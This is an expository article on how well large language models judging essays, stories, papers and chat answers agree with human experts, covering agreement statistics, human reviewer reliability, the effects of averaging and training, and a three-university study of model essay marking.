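# Language models as judges of quality: how well their verdicts stand in for those of human experts

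## How models are asked to judge quality, and how their verdicts are checked

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Since about 2023, people have also used these models to assess work, by giving the model an essay, a research paper or a short story and asking how good it is. A model used this way is called a model judge.

Suppose five examiners separately mark an essay that a 16-year-old in England wrote for the GCSE exam in English Language. Out of ten, they give it 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, and a model judge gives it 7. There is no answer key to check these marks against. The model's mark is close to the examiners' average of 6.4 and the same as one examiner's mark. It might be as informative as the average of five experts, or only as informative as one expert's mark. It might also be close to the average simply because most essays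 get a 6 or a 7. Telling these possibilities apart requires many essays, several human marks for each, and a careful definition of agreement.

Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, which includes reviews, criticism and other opinions about people's work. People then compare the models' answers, and developers train the models further to make the kind of answer people preferred more likely. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave this further training as a reason to expect models to agree with human judgement, but they did not test that explanation.

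### Scores, comparisons and rubrics

Users can ask a model to judge quality in two main ways. They can show it one essay and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10, or they can show it two essays and ask which is better, which is called pairwise comparison. Zheng and colleagues described both, along with a variant in which the model also sees a correct answer to mark against. This variant suits maths problems but is of little use for stories.

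Either request can come with a rubric, a set of written criteria for the judge to apply. For example, *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) compares ways of marking GCSE essays. The top level for language in the mark scheme requires vocabulary that is "precise and subtle, expressing complex ideas with clarity", while the bottom level requires only straightforward words and mostly accurate spelling of simple ones. The same examiners had much looser instructions when they compared essays in pairs. They were told to keep the exam's objectives in mind but not to re-mark anything, and that "gut reaction/instinct is fine". A prompt for a model can likewise contain a whole mark scheme or just the question of which essay is better.

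Scoring takes only one reading per essay, but the judge has to apply a consistent standard for what counts as a 7. Zheng and colleagues warned that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons do when the user switches judge models. Comparing two essays requires no such standard, but it doesn't show how good either one is, so the better of two bad essays still wins. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, and 150 essays make 11,175 of them. Walland and Benton collected judgements on 1,500 pairs, with each essay appearing in 20, and a statistical model turned the wins and losses into a single scale.

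A model can pick a winner in a pairwise comparison even when it gives the two answers almost equal scores separately. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers. When the models scored each answer separately, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet both still picked winners when comparing the answers directly. Yagubyan deliberately chose evenly matched pairs, and the discrepancy should be smaller where one answer is clearly better.

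### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel judgements of the same work agree. Validity is how well a judgement measures the quality it is meant to measure. Validity requires reliability, because a mark that depends heavily on who read the essay cannot track the essay's quality very well. Reliability does not establish validity, however. A program that marked essays by counting their words would be perfectly reliable, but it would be measuring length.

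Walland and Benton measured reliability and also looked for evidence of validity. Their examiners gave each essay a level for content and a level for technical accuracy, without finer marks within the levels. Reliability was 0.63 with one examiner per essay and 0.90 with five. The researchers then compared the results with the same pupils' marks on a similar essay from another paper in the same exam. The correlation was 0.62 for one examiner and 0.73 for five. It rose less than reliability did, perhaps partly because the other essay had only one marker, whose errors lower the correlation. The researchers treat this check as one small piece of evidence about validity, which seems right, since the examiners and the other essay's marker could overlook the same things.

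### What the agreement figures measure

Studies of model judges report agreement in several ways, and a judge can do well on one measure and very badly on another. Suppose examiners give five essays average marks of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and three judges mark the same essays.

| | Examiners' average | Reversed judge | Strict judge | Constant judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 2 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Essay B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
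| Essay C | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Essay D | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Essay E | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Rank correlation with examiners | | −1 | 1 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error | | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Weighted kappa | | −1 | 0.56 | 0 |

The reversed judge gives the same set of marks as the examiners, so its average and spread match theirs, but it ranks the essays in the opposite order, with the worst at the top. A study that reports only matching averages or spreads has not ruled out such a reversal.

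Rank correlation measures how similarly two judges order the same works, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. It does not measure severity, so the strict judge scores 1 despite marking every essay too low. It does rule out the constant judge, whose rank correlation is undefined because it puts the essays in no order.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's mark and the human one. It is easy to read, but it favors cautious marking. The constant judge has the smallest error of the three even though it doesn't tell the essays apart at all. This is a danger with exam marks because most of them are near the middle. The measure also needs both sides to use the same scale. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, a 2026 paper on qualitative research, first had to rescale the model's scores to fit the human scale of 1 to 5.

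Weighted kappa is a common choice for essay marks. It measures agreement on an ordered scale, corrects for chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, usually by the square of the distance. With squared distances, it equals 1 minus the ratio of two averages. The first is the average squared gap between the two judges' marks on the same essays, and the second is the average squared gap expected if their marks were paired at random. For the strict judge, these averages are 4.4 and 10, which gives a kappa of 0.56. The constant judge gets 0 because it does no better than random pairing.

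Correcting for chance can make high agreement look low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments from peer reviews were correct. They agreed on 85.8% of them, yet unweighted kappa was only 0.28. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, because the scientists called most comments correct. Some researchers think kappa is too harsh when most judgments fall into one category. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German journal, used an alternative formula and found substantial agreement among reviewers on acceptance, though not on rejection. The reviewers' recommendations had no association with how often the papers were later cited. Citations are a rough guide to quality, but the result is a warning against treating agreement as validity.

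The last measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the works themselves. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, give the example of grant applications, where a value of 0.75 means that three quarters of the variation comes from differences between applications and the rest comes from the reviewers and the circumstances. The figure depends on how varied the works are. Of the four Norwegian funders in their study, the one whose reviewers gave the closest scores also had the lowest intraclass correlation, 0.18, because its applications all got similar scores, which left little variation between them. Rank correlation also falls when the works are similar, so a model judge will look worse on a set of similar essays than on a mixed one.

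### How far human experts agree

It is hard to judge a model by any of these numbers without knowing how closely human raters agree with one another. That agreement is the human ceiling, and it is low for research papers.

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in reviewers' ratings came from differences between the manuscripts. The average kappa was 0.17. These figures probably overstate agreement, because larger studies reported less of it and the researchers suspect that small studies were published mainly when their agreement was high.

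Later work has not found better agreement among reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues started from 134,991 reviews of grant applications and found an intraclass correlation between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review, and between 0.50 and 0.65 for the mean of the three to five reviews that a typical application received. Adjusting every score for how harsh or lenient the reviewer usually was would have cut disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviewers whom the funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed more than general panel members did, by about 15% of the average disagreement, though they may have received the most complicated applications.

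The most concrete evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which two separate committees judged the same 882 papers. They reached different decisions on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Their average scores correlated at about 0.58. Agreement was worst on the top papers. One committee chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. An earlier run in 2014, with 166 papers, gave much the same result.

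Reviewers at ICLR, another machine learning conference, also often disagree in their individual scores. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of reviewers who had read the same paper and found that 33.9% of the pairs gave it the same score and 19.7% gave scores at least four points apart.

Walland and Benton found a reliability of 0.63 for a single essay examiner, well above the figures for a single peer reviewer. For ordinary GCSE marking, which uses fine marks within each level, they cite earlier estimates of 0.61 to 0.73, but these are only a rough guide because they come from the writing of 11-year-olds. The studies also calculate reliability differently, so the exact size of the gap between essays and research papers is less certain than its existence.

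Some scholars of peer review do not regard disagreement as a defect. Bornmann and colleagues quote the argument that a panel with low agreement may be a competent one, because it covers a wide range of views on what good research is. An editor who picks one specialist and one generalist should expect them to differ. Hesselberg and colleagues accept this up to a point, but they compare reviews to thermometer readings. A difference of 0.3 °C between two readings is acceptable, but a difference of 3 °C makes the thermometer unusable, however good the reason for it. The two positions are compatible if several people review each work and somebody combines their views, but not if the decision rests on one opinion.

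*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, a 2026 study of grant reviewing, argues that weak agreement between experts limits how much agreement anyone can expect from a model, so a modest correlation need not mean that the model is a bad judge. That is correct, but a mediocre judge would also produce a modest correlation. Where experts barely agree, their scores cannot distinguish a good judge from a mediocre one unless there are many scores for each work.

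The model and the experts also have to be compared against the same standard. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a model judge correlated better with the average of 16 experts than the experts did with one another. That average contains much less noise than one person's score, so almost any sensible judge will match it better than it matches an individual. The result therefore doesn't show that the model outperformed the experts. A fairer test would compare each expert with the average of the other 15, and then compare the model with those same averages.

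On some tasks, human raters agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers written by language models, and the average correlation between two raters was 0.967. If a model judge disagrees with people who agree that closely, human inconsistency can't explain the disagreement.

### The 2023 result on chat answers

Much of the early confidence in model judges comes from a study by Zheng and colleagues. They had six chatbots answer 80 questions, then collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, voted on the same pairs and agreed with the human voters 85% of the time. The humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. On votes from a public website where anyone could compare two chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time.

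These figures, including the "over 80%", leave out ties, so they cover only pairs on which both judges had a clear preference. The researchers showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever its verdict changed with the order. Leaving out ties reduced the main comparison from 1,343 votes to 859. With ties included, GPT-4 still agreed with humans about as often (66%) as humans agreed with each other (63%). Guessing would give 33%.

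The result was a good reason to use GPT-4 for ranking chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence about expert judgement. The 58 voters were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers counted as experts because they were more skilled than typical online workers. They chose between chatbot answers, many of which differed a lot in quality. GPT-4 agreed with the voters about 70% of the time when two chatbots were closely matched, and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. An examiner deciding between neighbouring grades, or a conference choosing among its borderline papers, mostly has to make the more difficult, close comparisons.

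Early evidence also suggested that the type of human rater matters. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on 20 collections of human judgements about language. Where the judgements were on a graded scale, every model correlated better with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts may rely on surface features that models also pick up, while experts apply stricter criteria. The experts and non-experts had mostly rated different material, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap. GPT-4o, the best of the models on average, reached a mean rank correlation of 0.50 on the graded tasks. That figure is out of date because models have improved enormously since then, but only studies that use real examiners, reviewers and professional writers can show whether models still agree less with experts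 than with non-experts.

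## What a model's verdict could be an average of

When a model judge gives an essay 7 out of 10, its users hope the score works like the average of many experts' marks. Three kinds of averaging could produce such a score, and each removes different errors.

One possibility is that the verdict is an average of many people's judgements. Critics, teachers and reviewers wrote some of the text that developers trained the model on, and paid raters later compared its answers. If the verdict averages all these judgements, one person's severity may cancel another's generosity. The averaging would happen during training, so the user could not repeat it or check whose judgements went in.

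A verdict could also be an average over repeated runs of the same model. A model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the program usually picks one partly at random, so an essay can get 6 on one run and 7 on the next. Averaging many runs removes that randomness, but if the model overrates long essays by one mark, their average mark will still be one too high. Instead of repeating runs, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, showed models two stories and recorded the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", which are the shares of the verdicts that each story would get over a very large number of runs.

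Users can also average the verdicts of different models. This reduces biases specific to one model, but not those that all the models share.

### What averaging can remove

Suppose that each expert's mark is the sum of the work's true standing and that expert's own error. Suppose also that 30% of the variation in marks comes from real differences between works and 70% from errors. One expert's reliability is then 0.3, close to the figure that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal reviewers. If five experts err independently, averaging their marks divides the error variance by five, from 0.7 to 0.14, and leaves the 0.3 as it was. The reliability of their mean is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14), or about 0.68. For k raters who each have reliability r, this becomes the Spearman-Brown formula:

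reliability of the mean = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Walland and Benton's figures for essay examiners fit the formula, since a reliability of 0.63 for one examiner gives 0.90 for five. Preference ratings need more people to be as reliable. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of how people rate written and spoken answers, found a reliability of 0.241 for one person rating text. The formula gives 0.49 for three such raters and 0.74 for nine.

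"True standing" here means whatever the raters have in common, which includes any error that they all make, such as overrating long essays.

Errors in the human marks also limit how well any judge can appear to do. If a human's marks have reliability R, they correlate with true standing at √R, so even a perfect judge would correlate at only √0.5, or about 0.71, with one human whose reliability is 0.5. To correct for this, researchers divide the observed correlation by √R, which estimates how well the judge would match a human average free of individual error.

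In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), three people and five models rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On whether an answer met the checkable requirements of the task, the average correlation was 0.418 between a model and a person and 0.474 between two people. When the researchers compared the same model scores with the mean of the three people's scores, the correlation rose to 0.519. The mean's higher reliability explains the rise. The mean of three raters has a reliability of 0.73, compared with 0.474 for one rater, and 0.418 × √(0.73/0.474) = 0.519. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would wrongly suggest that the models did better than the people, because only the first figure uses the mean of three people.

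After the correction, the models' correlation with an error-free human average is about 0.61 on this question. On linguistic acceptability, which is more subjective, the correlation was 0.207 between a model and a person and 0.357 between two people. The correction raises the model's figure to only 0.35, so noisy raters explain some of the weak agreement, but not most of it.

Both calculations assume independent errors, and model judges often make the same mistakes. If n judges have equally large errors with a mean correlation of r, the error variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one judge. An average of m independent judges would have 1/m times the variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

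m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.39 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation never raises this figure above 1/r, or about 2.6.

| Raters or judges averaged | Reliability of the mean (one rater: 0.3, independent errors) | A perfect judge's correlation with that mean | Effective number of judges (errors correlate at 0.39) |
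|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.4 |

The same limit applies to the people who produced the training data. If critics' errors correlated at 0.2, averaging the verdicts of a million critics would be no more accurate than averaging those of five independent ones.

### How other people's judgements could enter a verdict

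To predict the text of a review or a teacher's comments on an essay, a model has to learn which features of a work tend to bring praise and which bring complaints. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a model that learns perfectly from many experts who answer the same questions. The probability it gives each answer is the average of the experts' probabilities. If the model picks answers at random according to those probabilities, it does only as well as the experts do on average, so it cannot beat the best of them. But if it always picks the most probable answer, it is in effect taking a majority vote, which can beat every individual expert when the experts make different mistakes.

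Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained three small models on records of online games, limiting the players to ratings of up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. With almost all the randomness removed from their choice of moves, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone they had learned from. The third did not surpass its players, which the researchers put down to a lack of diversity in its training games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated for a model to surpass them in this way.

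It is less clear that critics meet this condition, because a generation of critics can share a prejudice, and there is no final result to expose it in the way that losing a game exposes a bad move. The most common mark can also differ from the average. If 40% of reviewers would give a story 4, 35% would give it 7 and 25% would give it 8, the most common mark is 4 but the average is about 6. A model that had perfectly learned how often these reviewers give each mark would answer 4 with the randomness turned off. To get the 6, the user would have to average many random runs or calculate the average from the model's probabilities.

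Developers commonly use the paid raters' comparisons to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. They then adjust the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters have leanings of their own. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesised that people are more likely to believe a text if it sounds assertive or uses complex language. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 research in which raters tended to favour the more predictable of two equally correct answers. Adding raters would not remove a preference that most of them share.

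Training can also turn a narrow majority among raters into near unanimity in the model's answers. Under one standard method, according to *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is its reward and β is how strongly training favors higher reward. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, but slightly more raters prefer the first, so its reward is 0.1 higher. The model then gives the first answer 52.5% of the time with β at 1, 73% with β at 10, and more than 99% with β at 50. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this concentration "preference collapse". A mean would count the minority's view in proportion to its numbers, but a model with preference collapse does not.

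### Whose taste models reproduce

On films, models lean towards the critics. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) asked eight models which film they preferred in pairs drawn from 200 films, with 20,000 comparisons per model. Films that critics acclaimed but few people had paid to see beat box-office hits without critical acclaim in 66% to 88% of their pairings. The typical hit had about 12 times as many user votes on the film site IMDb, so the models were not simply favouring the films people mention most. The larger of the two models from each company leaned further towards the critics. But the strongest single predictor of a film's position in the models' rankings was its average rating from IMDb users.

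The models saw only titles and years, so the study is good evidence about which published opinions models reproduce. But there are no published opinions about an essay no one has read. To judge it as critics would, a model must have learned the criteria critics use as well as their verdicts on other works.

In law, by contrast, *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that most of the eight models it tested came closer to lay people than to legal professionals from elite law schools. All three groups answered the same questions about whether contract terms were fair and enforceable, and the models were told to answer as a person would. In a study of literary writing, *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model's scores for novelty predicted the preferences of both experts and a crowd, but its scores for whether expressions made sense in context predicted only the crowd's.

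Reward models offer evidence of whose opinions the feedback stage may favour. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven of them with the answers that different groups of Americans gave in opinion surveys. The models varied in how closely they matched the public overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They most closely matched people from the South and people with less formal education. Opinions on social questions are an uncertain guide to taste in essays, but these groups don't write most film criticism, so the training text and the feedback could push a verdict in different directions.

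### What feedback training does to variety

Most of the evidence that feedback training narrows models comes from their writing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a measure where 1 means the same content. Different models also gave similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the baseline was answers to unrelated requests, and that any two answers to the same request will look alike by that standard. The original study also had no human answers for comparison. This is a good objection, but it does not show that the models are as varied as people.

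A model that writes more predictably after training need not prefer more predictable writing when it judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested two families of small models, from the raw version through each stage of training. Every version wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. After training, the stories were 7% to 9% more predictable in one family and about 24% to 25% more predictable in the other. But when the researchers asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point, though they could not rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

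Training did change other habits. When asked which story was "more creative", the trained models became more inclined to pick longer stories and, in most cases, to pick by position. They also stopped answering that question sensibly. One preferred a jumbled version of a story to the original 87% of the time, though every model passed the same test when asked which story was "better". These models are far smaller than today's best, which may not make such errors. Still, the result shows that evidence that a model writes more narrowly cannot replace evidence about how it judges.

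Jiang and colleagues also studied judging, with 25 human ratings for each answer. Models' scores tracked the average rating less well when raters disagreed or when answers were similar in quality. Models may reproduce one taste and miss the others, but any judge's correlation with the average tends to fall on such answers. The result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well individual people's scores track the same averages.

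### Three targets

The simplest target for a model's verdict is what most readers like, which anyone can measure by asking enough readers. Another is what the average expert would say. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found that people who rate stories fall into two main groups. The group made up mostly of lay readers gave more weight to rich but accessible language, while the mostly expert group gave more to themes, expressive style and the story's emotional course. A judge that matched one group perfectly would therefore miss some of what the other values.

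The Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed a third target in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". He sought "a rule, by which the various sentiments of men may be reconciled", and his answer was the joint verdict of ideal critics. These are people with good sense and fine perception who have practised, have compared many works and are free from prejudice. Such critics are rare. Adding more ordinary experts to an average would not produce their verdict, because averaging removes individual errors but leaves any prejudice that the profession shares.

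Ideal critics might not agree with one another. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that their joint verdict sets the standard because it includes their blameless differences, not because they converge. On that reading, a single average hides differences that matter, since a story that every ideal critic scores 6 has the same average as one that half of them score 3 and the rest score 9.

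Hume's target is hard to use because nobody can ask an ideal critic. In *I've Solved Content Discovery!*, the blogger philosophybear suggests letting the raters choose their own better judges. Suppose two readers agree that a third has better judgement than either of them. If a model's scores match the third reader's more closely than the first two readers' scores do, the model is a better judge than those two by their own standard. For a blog's essay contest, philosophybear proposes finding 10 to 20 people whose collective judgement the blog's readers would rate above their own, and comparing the model with them.

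The proposal is feasible. Even if each person's reliability were only 0.3, the average of 15 people would have a reliability of about 0.87. But readers may defer to people who are famous or who share their outlook, and then the chosen panel would have the same blind spots as the crowd. Matching the panel's verdicts would still be a harder test than matching the crowd's votes.

A model could plausibly track the first two targets, since its training includes the opinions of both ordinary readers and experts. It has one of the advantages Hume attributed to a good critic, because it has learned from far more works than any person could compare. It is harder to believe that a system that learned from other people's preferences is free from prejudice.

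### Whether the prompt can change the target

Changing the question can change the verdict a lot. Jee and Shaw found that three ways of asking about preference produced similar film rankings, with an average rank correlation of about 0.85. When they asked what the model would recommend to a general audience, the ranking correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31. The models had evidently learned that audiences and critics want different things. But asking a model about an audience's taste doesn't necessarily give an accurate picture of it. In philosophybear's contest experiment, asking a model to predict the readers' votes seemed to match those votes better than asking about quality, but the predictions also favoured stereotypically masculine essays, which the readers did not.

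Training can weaken this control. Dierking and colleagues trained three models towards one side of cultural disagreements such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon gave that side's answer by default on nearly all new questions, and with more training they also became worse at answering from the other side when told to. This was mostly because they could no longer identify which answer fitted the other view, and further training on that skill alone restored much of the lost ability. Commercial models go through much less one-sided training, so this result shows what can happen but doesn't measure the effect on them. Elle tried to steer reward models towards particular groups by prompting and found no evidence that it worked.

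Asking the model about separate qualities and combining its answers outside the model may be more reliable. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two models picked different winners, they agreed 85.9% of the time on which answer had more of a given attribute. They differed in how much weight they gave each attribute. But they agreed less often on some important attributes, and only 64% of the time on factual accuracy.

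Cao and colleagues then kept each model's attribute judgements and fitted new weights to match a chosen set of reference verdicts. Average agreement with those verdicts rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, although much of the gain came from one dataset with very clear differences of style. The researchers also tried putting the six most important attributes into a rubric. In three cases out of four, the models did worse with the rubric than with fitted weights on the same six attributes, and in the fourth they did about equally well. A prompt can direct a model to particular attributes, but it gives less control over how much each one counts. Refitting the weights could also move a verdict from popular taste towards expert taste, if there are expert verdicts to fit them to.

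### Pooled expertise or common taste

A model's verdict could be an average of expert opinion, because the training text contains a lot of skilled judgement. Good reviewers explain what they admire, and their moods and blind spots differ, so a model can most easily learn the pattern they share. Chess shows that a model can play better than any of the people it imitates. The film study shows that critics' opinions can outweigh a much larger volume of popular discussion, and do so more in larger models. Feedback training need not undo this, since Nik Khah and Bahreini found that it changed models' writing much more than their preference for predictable stories. A model might then judge overall quality soundly without being able to state its criteria, as an experienced examiner sometimes does.

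If this account is right, a model's verdict should match the average of the other experts' verdicts at least as well as a typical expert's does. When experts and ordinary readers disagree about a work, the model should agree with the experts. Its verdict should hardly change when someone makes a text longer or more polished without improving the content. Different models should also make fairly different mistakes, so that adding models to a panel keeps making its verdict better.

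The opposing case is that a model could predict people's ratings fairly well from surface features such as length, confident wording and familiar phrasing, without assessing an essay's argument. Good writers also tend to be fluent, so such a model would agree with experts to some extent. It would probably do worse on subjective writing preferences, where errors and plain incompetence are less likely to separate the texts. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 models on such preferences and found that they picked the preferred text only 53.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

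The ratings from India also fit this account. Mukherjee and colleagues found that models agreed with one another on linguistic acceptability as closely as people did, but agreed with people only 58% as closely. On the checkable requirements, the models' agreement with people reached 88% of the human level. The models evidently shared some standard that the human raters did not apply. This supports shared surface cues more than common taste, because a model that had absorbed popular taste should have matched the raters more closely. The models may also be weaker in these languages than in English.

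If this second account is right, a model should agree with lay readers more than with experts where the two differ, and lengthening or polishing a text should raise its score. Different models should make mostly the same errors, so adding models to a panel should soon stop improving its verdicts. Agreement with experts should fall sharply once all the works are competently written. Both accounts predict good agreement with experts on a mix of excellent and terrible essays, because the better essays there are also more fluent, so a high correlation on such a mix does not show which account is right.

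## Agreement with examiners on student essays

Researchers have often tested model judges on student essays because schools and universities hold many that people have already marked. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. Most of the weighted kappas and correlations between models and human raters fell between 0.30 and 0.80, but the full range of kappas was −0.10 to 0.97.

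Li and colleagues didn't calculate an average, because some studies reported only their best result and others reported dozens. They noticed that agreement was higher when the models were newer, when the prompt included detailed rubrics and example essays, and when the essays came from public collections of test essays rather than classroom work. In one study, ChatGPT's kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.53 when the prompt included examples of weaker and stronger essays. But the studies differed in many ways, so these patterns only suggest causes. Some models may also have seen the public essays during training. Only seven of the 65 studies used essays that tested knowledge of a subject, while 55 were about learning to write in a language, so the review is a poor guide to university marking.

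Part of the range comes from how harshly the models mark. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on two public sets of school essays. Two human raters agreed at a kappa of 0.72 on both sets, but no model got above 0.30. On one set, a Llama model from Meta had a kappa of 0.30 but a correlation of 0.57 with the same human rater, so it ordered the essays much better than its kappa suggests but used the scale differently. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), a similar Llama model got a kappa of 0.60 on a newer collection of school essays, where its average mark almost equalled the human one. When the models scored six separate traits on another collection, the best kappa was only 0.32.

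Two models can also rank essays equally well and still give very different marks. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays.

### Psychology essays at three universities

The most detailed evidence on university essays comes from OpRaise, a project led by researchers at Cambridge. It published *AI in University Assessment* in May 2026, and Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) published the full analysis, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, in October. The researchers collected 761 psychology essays and other long assignments from 125 students at Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. Academics had already marked all the work out of 100 as part of the students' degrees.

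Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked the same work. The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the assignments and kept the prompt that gave the smallest errors. They also combined the three models' marks into an ensemble, an average weighted towards the more accurate models. The table shows the ensemble's results. The degree bands are First (70 and above), upper second (60–69), lower second (50–59), third (40–49) and fail.

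| | Same degree band as examiners | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The band figures look worse when compared with a simple baseline. In Corsi and colleagues' test data, 53% of the Cambridge assignments and 36% of the Manchester ones had marks in the 60s. Giving every assignment an upper second would therefore have matched the examiners about as often as the ensemble did at Manchester, and only ten percentage points less often at Cambridge. The kappas and rank correlations show that the models did tell better work from worse, but only weakly at Manchester.

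Of the three models, GPT-5.4 had the highest kappa at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. The ensemble was no more accurate than the best single model at any university. Giving the models the university's full rubric did not help any of them, and it made Gemini's marks less accurate.

The study has no second human mark for comparison, so Corsi and colleagues cite earlier research on British psychology degrees, in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. The ensemble's rank correlation is within that range at Cambridge, near the bottom of it at Nottingham and below it at Manchester.

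The range is too wide to show how well the models judged the essays. If the examiners' marks had a reliability of 0.47, correcting for their noise would raise the ensemble's correlation to about 0.95 at Cambridge and 0.53 at Manchester. If the reliability were 0.93, the corrected figures would be only 0.67 and 0.37. The models might therefore have judged the Cambridge essays very well or only fairly well. They could have judged the Manchester work very well only if the marks there were much noisier than the earlier research suggests.

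When the report came out, the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* attributed the differences to the range of grades, which it described as narrowest at Cambridge. The later analysis does not support this. Nottingham had the narrowest range, and the mix of grades accounted for only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester. The models were less accurate on the Manchester work than on the Cambridge work within almost every degree band.

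The universities also set different kinds of work, with exam essays at Cambridge and coursework at Manchester that included research reports, case studies and reflective pieces. But the kind of assignment did not predict the size of the models' errors within a university. Less consistent marking at Manchester could also explain the difference, but nobody can check this without second marks.

The models agreed with one another far better than with the examiners. The intraclass correlation was 0.91 for the average of the three models' marks, which implies about 0.77 for a single model. Even so, all three put an assignment in the same degree band only 56% of the time. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester, where they matched the examiners worst, so agreement among several models does not guarantee that a mark is right.

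### What went with a high mark

OpRaise's May report called the models oversensitive to language. The models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider range of words, had more complex sentences or connected their ideas more explicitly, but these features were almost unrelated to the examiners' marks.

Corsi and colleagues' fuller analysis of 33 features changes that account. A combination of length and information density was the strongest predictor of both the examiners' marks and the models'. A richer vocabulary went with higher marks from both. Only one measure, of sentence complexity and readability, predicted the models' marks but not the examiners'.

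The models' marks still depended more on these features than the examiners' marks did. Together with the university, the features accounted for 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks, but only 11% of the variation in the examiners' marks. Part of the difference could be noise, because no feature of an essay can predict an examiner's random error. But even if the examiners' marks had a reliability of only 0.47, the features would explain about 24% of the variation that isn't noise, well below the figure for any model.

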